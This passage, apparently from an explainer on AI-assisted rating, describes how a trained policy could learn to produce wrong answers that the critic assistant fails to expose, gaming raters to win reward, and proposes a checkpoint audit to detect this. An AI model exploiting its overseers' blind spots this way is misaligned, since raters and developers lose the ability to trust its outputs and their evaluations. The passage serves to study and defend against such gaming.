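Shared blind spots can also make an assistant look better than it is. Suppose a critic exposes every error in half of the wrong dense answers and none in the other half. Raters then approve 0% of the first half and 70% of the second, or 35% overall, which is below the 49% threshold. But if the policy learns to produce only the second kind, approval of its wrong dense answers returns to 70%, and dense answers again get more reward than plain ones.

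People may not catch what the assistant misses. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments on confirmation bias, research questions written by GPT-4 didn't help people check GPT-4's answers.

A developer can test for this by training a policy against the assisted raters and repeating the earlier audit at several checkpoints. One group of raters judges the outputs with the assistant and another without it. If the assisted group's false positive rate starts well below the unassisted group's but rises to match it during training, the policy is learning to make errors that the assistant misses. The gold labels have to be independent of the assistant, or they may contain the same mistakes.
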